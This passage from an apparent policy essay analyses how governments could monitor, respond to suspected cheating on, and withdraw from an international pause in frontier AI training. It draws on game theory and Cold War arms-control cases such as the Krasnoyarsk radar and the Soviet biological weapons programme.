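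Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Deterring cheating requires more monitoring as this catch-up time shrinks. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs each side more than it gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. But if the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader from the start, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

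Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Still, the dates suggest that a fixed number of exempt chips is safer than a quota that grows each year. Gan also assumes that every finding of cheating is correct, which is least realistic at an exempt site.

### False alarms

Permanent retaliation works badly when alarms can be false. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the agreement has only a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years, even if nobody cheats.

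The formula can include this risk. Let *f* be the chance in each round that an honest party sets off the alarm. Cheating now raises the chance of retaliation from *f* to *q*, and honest parties must also expect the agreement to end by mistake at some point. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(1 − *f*)(*T* − *R*) + (*q* − *f*)(*R* − *P*)]

With *q* at 90 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.56. With *f* at 60 per cent, as at the exempt air-defence cluster, it is 1.43. δ cannot exceed 1, so restraint cannot last if governments retaliate whenever they see that sign. Shorter punishments would not help, because with these payoffs an alarm can support restraint only if cheats set it off more than twice as often as honest parties do. Requiring two independent signs would narrowly meet that standard, since cheats would show both 81 per cent of the time and honest parties 36 per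 cent.

Economists have studied a similar problem in price-fixing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes firms that agree to limit output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if customers buy less. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms raise output for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

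In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still carry out the punishment, because otherwise each would have a reason to overproduce. Parties to an AI suspension could likewise agree on a fixed-length response, which would deter cheating without letting one false alarm end the agreement.

This is harder for governments than for firms. Firms all see the same price, but a government often acts on secret intelligence, so the two sides may disagree about whether a response has been triggered. A month of resumed training also produces new weights that remain after the training stops, whereas a price war can end without lasting effects.

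*Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who retaliate only after a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the other side is complying. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but catches cheating later or misses more of it. A forbidden run at an exempt cluster may take only a day, leaving little time to collect more readings.

Better statistics also cannot reveal a purpose that leaves no trace. In international politics, the security dilemma arises when measures that make one state safer make others less safe. It is less severe when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. A fortress is plainly defensive because it cannot advance into another country. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack even though they may seem just as defensive, as when Egypt used them to cover its attack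 across the Suez Canal in 1973.

A small model that can only sort radar returns is more like the fortress, while a general-purpose model is more like the missiles, and even an owner with good intentions may be unable to prove them.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct interceptors. An agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars that tracked objects in space.

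In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, including missile fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. Some American officials thought it could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

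Each government had internal evidence that contradicted its public account. According to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, the CIA concluded in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in early warning, and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. In December a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note that the radar conflicted with the treaty because it faced inward. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published the note. The Soviet Union had therefore abused the exemption, but for a less dangerous purpose than the one Washington alleged. A government that considers only honest use and a secret bid for superiority can miss this third possibility.

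In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction. US Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling the site would be enough. A Soviet memo that November, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), answered the charge by complaining about a new American radar in Greenland.

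In August 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov offered to fit baffles that would restrict the radar to space tracking, and to let Americans inspect them. He later suggested that the two countries operate the radar together. The United States refused both offers because they would not restore "lead time protection", according to the U.S. State Department's *277. Editorial Note*. A large radar takes years to build, so banning one gives the other side years of warning before a missile defence is ready. Once the radar is built, that warning is gone, whatever its owner uses it for. The same objection applies to an exempt AI cluster, because a promise to run only approved work leaves the chips and staff in place for a forbidden run.

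The United States told Moscow that it would conclude no further strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, according to the U.S. State Department's *294. Editorial Note*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington had also threatened to declare a "material breach", which could have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty. President Reagan left office in January 1989 without declaring one.

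In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that Moscow would dismantle the radar. In October, six years after the discovery, he publicly admitted that it violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, but Hoffman notes that Shevardnadze had signed the memo of November 1987. The inspection visit probably helped, but Moscow gave up the radar when it wanted a new arms agreement more than it wanted to keep the radar.

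### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that protective or other peaceful work cannot justify. For example, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention has no inspectors, and a complaint about a breach goes to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed vaccines and medicines. Equipment for weapons and for medical work looked much the same, and Western intelligence underestimated a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

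In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In March 1980, the US government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible because people can catch anthrax that way.

The dispute continued until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Gorbachev, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their Soviet hosts denied everything and obstructed parts of the inspection, which made the visitors more suspicious.

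President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, about 13 years after the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims they could trace had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

The wider dispute continued after the admission. Russia agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Finke notes that in 2025 the United States still accused Russia of violating the convention.

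The permission for protective work gave the weapons programme a credible reason to have its buildings, staff and supplies. A defence exemption for AI research could provide similar cover for a banned project, and the outside world might again not find out until someone defected.

### India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion

Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements left unclear whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were both promoting nuclear explosions for civil purposes.

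Canada noticed the gap before India used it. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian supplies to develop an explosive device. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the reactor. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Everyone knew the explosion had happened, so the dispute was only about its purpose. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Canada had to argue over what a bilateral promise meant.

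Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries began to coordinate their controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan had already started work towards a bomb after losing a war with India in 1971, and it stepped up the effort.

India maintained its account for more than two decades. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb. In May 1998 India tested several more devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, and Pakistan held its own tests the same month.

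No inspection could have settled this dispute, because the same device could serve peaceful or military purposes. Canada needed a rule that banned every nuclear explosion, whatever India called it. Pakistan and the exporting countries acted long before India's admission. An AI exemption defined only by peaceful or defensive purpose would lead to the same kind of dispute, and rivals would probably respond to the capability, as Pakistan did.

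### How China and the United States read each other in 2026

How a government interprets a warning sign depends on what it already believes about the other side's motives. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI development if other leading laboratories did the same. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a sceptical Chinese reading from Fudan University, notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days earlier and suggests that a pause could protect the company's lead.

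They also see a national-security motive. They argue that Anthropic's two best-known restrictions on military use mainly protect Americans and leave foreign military and intelligence work largely unrestricted. They add that the Pentagon agreed on 1 May with eight other technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, where outsiders cannot easily monitor it. They warn that company-led pauses could become tools of geopolitical competition.

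These are the views of five researchers, not of the Chinese government, but many Chinese readers would find this explanation easy to believe if the United States proposed a suspension with a broad defence exemption. The researchers also quote American critics with similar suspicions, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its position.

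American suspicion focuses more on the Chinese state. Since 2022 the US government has justified its chip export controls partly by arguing that China would use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces. American officials also point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology can support the army. On that view, even an exempt hospital computing cluster in China might be a reserve of computing power for the military. Chinese officials describe the export controls as an attempt to hold back their country's development.

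Such beliefs change the odds a government calculates. A government that first puts the chance of cheating at 30 per cent, rather than 10, would raise it to 39 per cent after one weak sign from an exempt site. It would need 8 such independent signs to reach 90 per cent, while a government that started at 10 per cent would need 11. Two governments could therefore look at the same meter and disagree in good faith about what it proved.

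Before the suspension begins, the parties could agree on what normal operation looks like at each exempt site. If the owner also gave notice of exercises and alerts, unexplained heavy use would be rarer among honest operators, so it would be stronger evidence of abuse.

### Questions, a joint commission and inspections

A private question is usually the best first response. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that receives a formal concern must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A 10,000-chip cluster could complete four training runs of 10^24 FLOP in five days. The party raising the concern should therefore also ask the owner to preserve its records immediately and leave any unexplained chips idle.

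Asking the owner about a suspected abuse calms the dispute if the owner can answer with something the other side can check, such as a record of an air-defence alert. Asking in private also lets the owner correct a breach without public humiliation. In 1988 Karpov asked that, if the Soviet Union gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". The draft makes it harder to keep the matter private because it requires the concerned party to inform the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time.

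Asking about a suspected abuse can make matters worse if the question reveals how the asker got its information, or if the owner responds by inventing an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths and then had to defend that story for years.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, a joint commission can examine it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a Standing Consultative Commission for complaints about arms treaties. The Carter administration said in 1979 that in every case it had raised, either the Soviet activity had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, argued that the United States had accepted the violations. He considered the commission suitable for ambiguities but not for cheating.

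Perle's distinction is useful even if his view of the record was too harsh. A commission can settle whether a meter was faulty or whether two model updates count as one training run. A commission is less useful when one side is lying, because that side can use the talks to gain time and make counter-charges. A deadline of perhaps two weeks would limit the delay.

A challenge inspection can provide new evidence. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision and allows up to 20 inspections a year in any one party's territory. Both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, and either of the Council's two initial members can veto the inspection.

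An inspection is most likely to calm a dispute if the evidence will still be there a day later and the two sides have agreed on what result would clear the owner. Undeclared chips are hard to remove in a day, especially if officials are watching the exits, but an operator can delete model weights in minutes.

A government may refuse an inspection even when the accusation against it is false, though refusing can make it look guilty. The Pentagon claimed in 1985 that lasers at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test site, could attack satellites. In February 1987 Soviet leaders rejected Velikhov's proposal to let Americans see the site, after officials warned that the visitors would notice how old the equipment was. When a group visited in 1989, the American physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to ones that industry could easily buy, according to Hoffman.

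If cheats refused inspections 90 per cent of the time and honest defence ministries 60 per cent, a refusal would raise suspicion no more than heavy power use did in the first calculation. A duty to offer other evidence, as under managed access, would make refusals more informative.

### Matching exemptions and partial resumption

If doubt remains, the worried party can claim a matching exemption. Suppose China cannot tell why an exempt American cluster has grown by 1,000 chips. The agreement could allow China to add 1,000 chips to one of its own exempt clusters, under the same limits, until the United States removed or explained the increase. Pentagon officials suggested a rougher version in the 1980s, calling for "offsetting violations" in response to Soviet cheating.

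Matching helps most when the parties disagree about what the equipment is for but can count it. It removes some of the advantage without requiring proof of bad faith, and a party with an honest need can hardly object to the other having the same permission. It also doubles the computing that nobody can fully check. If each side finds the other's new chips suspicious, both clusters may keep growing. A ceiling on total computing and an automatic end date would reduce that danger. Matching would be a poor answer to suspected training, because the second party would have to train a model too.

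Partial resumption goes further by restarting some of the suspended work. It resembles a remedy in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets one side of a two-party treaty suspend all or part of it after the other commits a material breach. Because that remedy requires more than a suspected breach, an AI agreement would need its own rule for suspicions that remain unresolved after a set time.

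The rule should begin with steps that a government can reverse. The government might first resume using a halted model, and later prepare chips and staff for training. New training should come last, because the weights will remain after the dispute ends. Limiting the response to a fixed term, as in Green and Porter's model, also makes it easier to distinguish from a breakout.

A limited response can calm a dispute if both sides accepted it in advance and the suspected party knows what would end it. It is more likely to escalate the dispute if it begins without warning. The other government may then see heavy power use, conclude that a breakout has begun and respond in the same way.

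The threat to resume work also has to be believable. In Gan's example, a government that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it would carry out the threat. A government that feared AI development much more than it feared losing its lead might prefer to wait, and a cheater that knew this would have less reason to stop.

### Withdrawal

Finke recommends letting a party to an AI agreement withdraw after "extraordinary events" if it gives four months' notice. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should let the parties stay ahead of that country. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the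 withdrawal clause.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them during that time. After it leaves, other parties may still act against it if it appears to be developing superintelligence, with military action as a last resort. These terms make withdrawal unattractive for a country that only wants to resume AI development. But a government that is leaving because it believes its rival is already cheating is unlikely to disable its own chips first.

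Four months is also a long time to wait if the rival is already training, because the 10,000-chip cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in that time. In Gan's example, if a government had to wait four months before restarting, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after about the fourth month of the pause instead of the nineteenth.

Notice of withdrawal can calm a dispute by forcing negotiations. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after talks with the United States it suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, not because it had caught Russia cheating. A government can therefore use a clause allowing withdrawal over "extraordinary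 events" when it has changed its mind, as well as when it has suffered a breach.

An AI agreement should separate the right to respond from the right to leave. It could let a government resume limited work within days if its rival failed to answer a serious concern, but still require months of notice for full withdrawal. Inspections and metering should continue throughout the notice period, because that is when each side has the strongest reason to prepare for a race and the greatest need to know whether the other has started racing.
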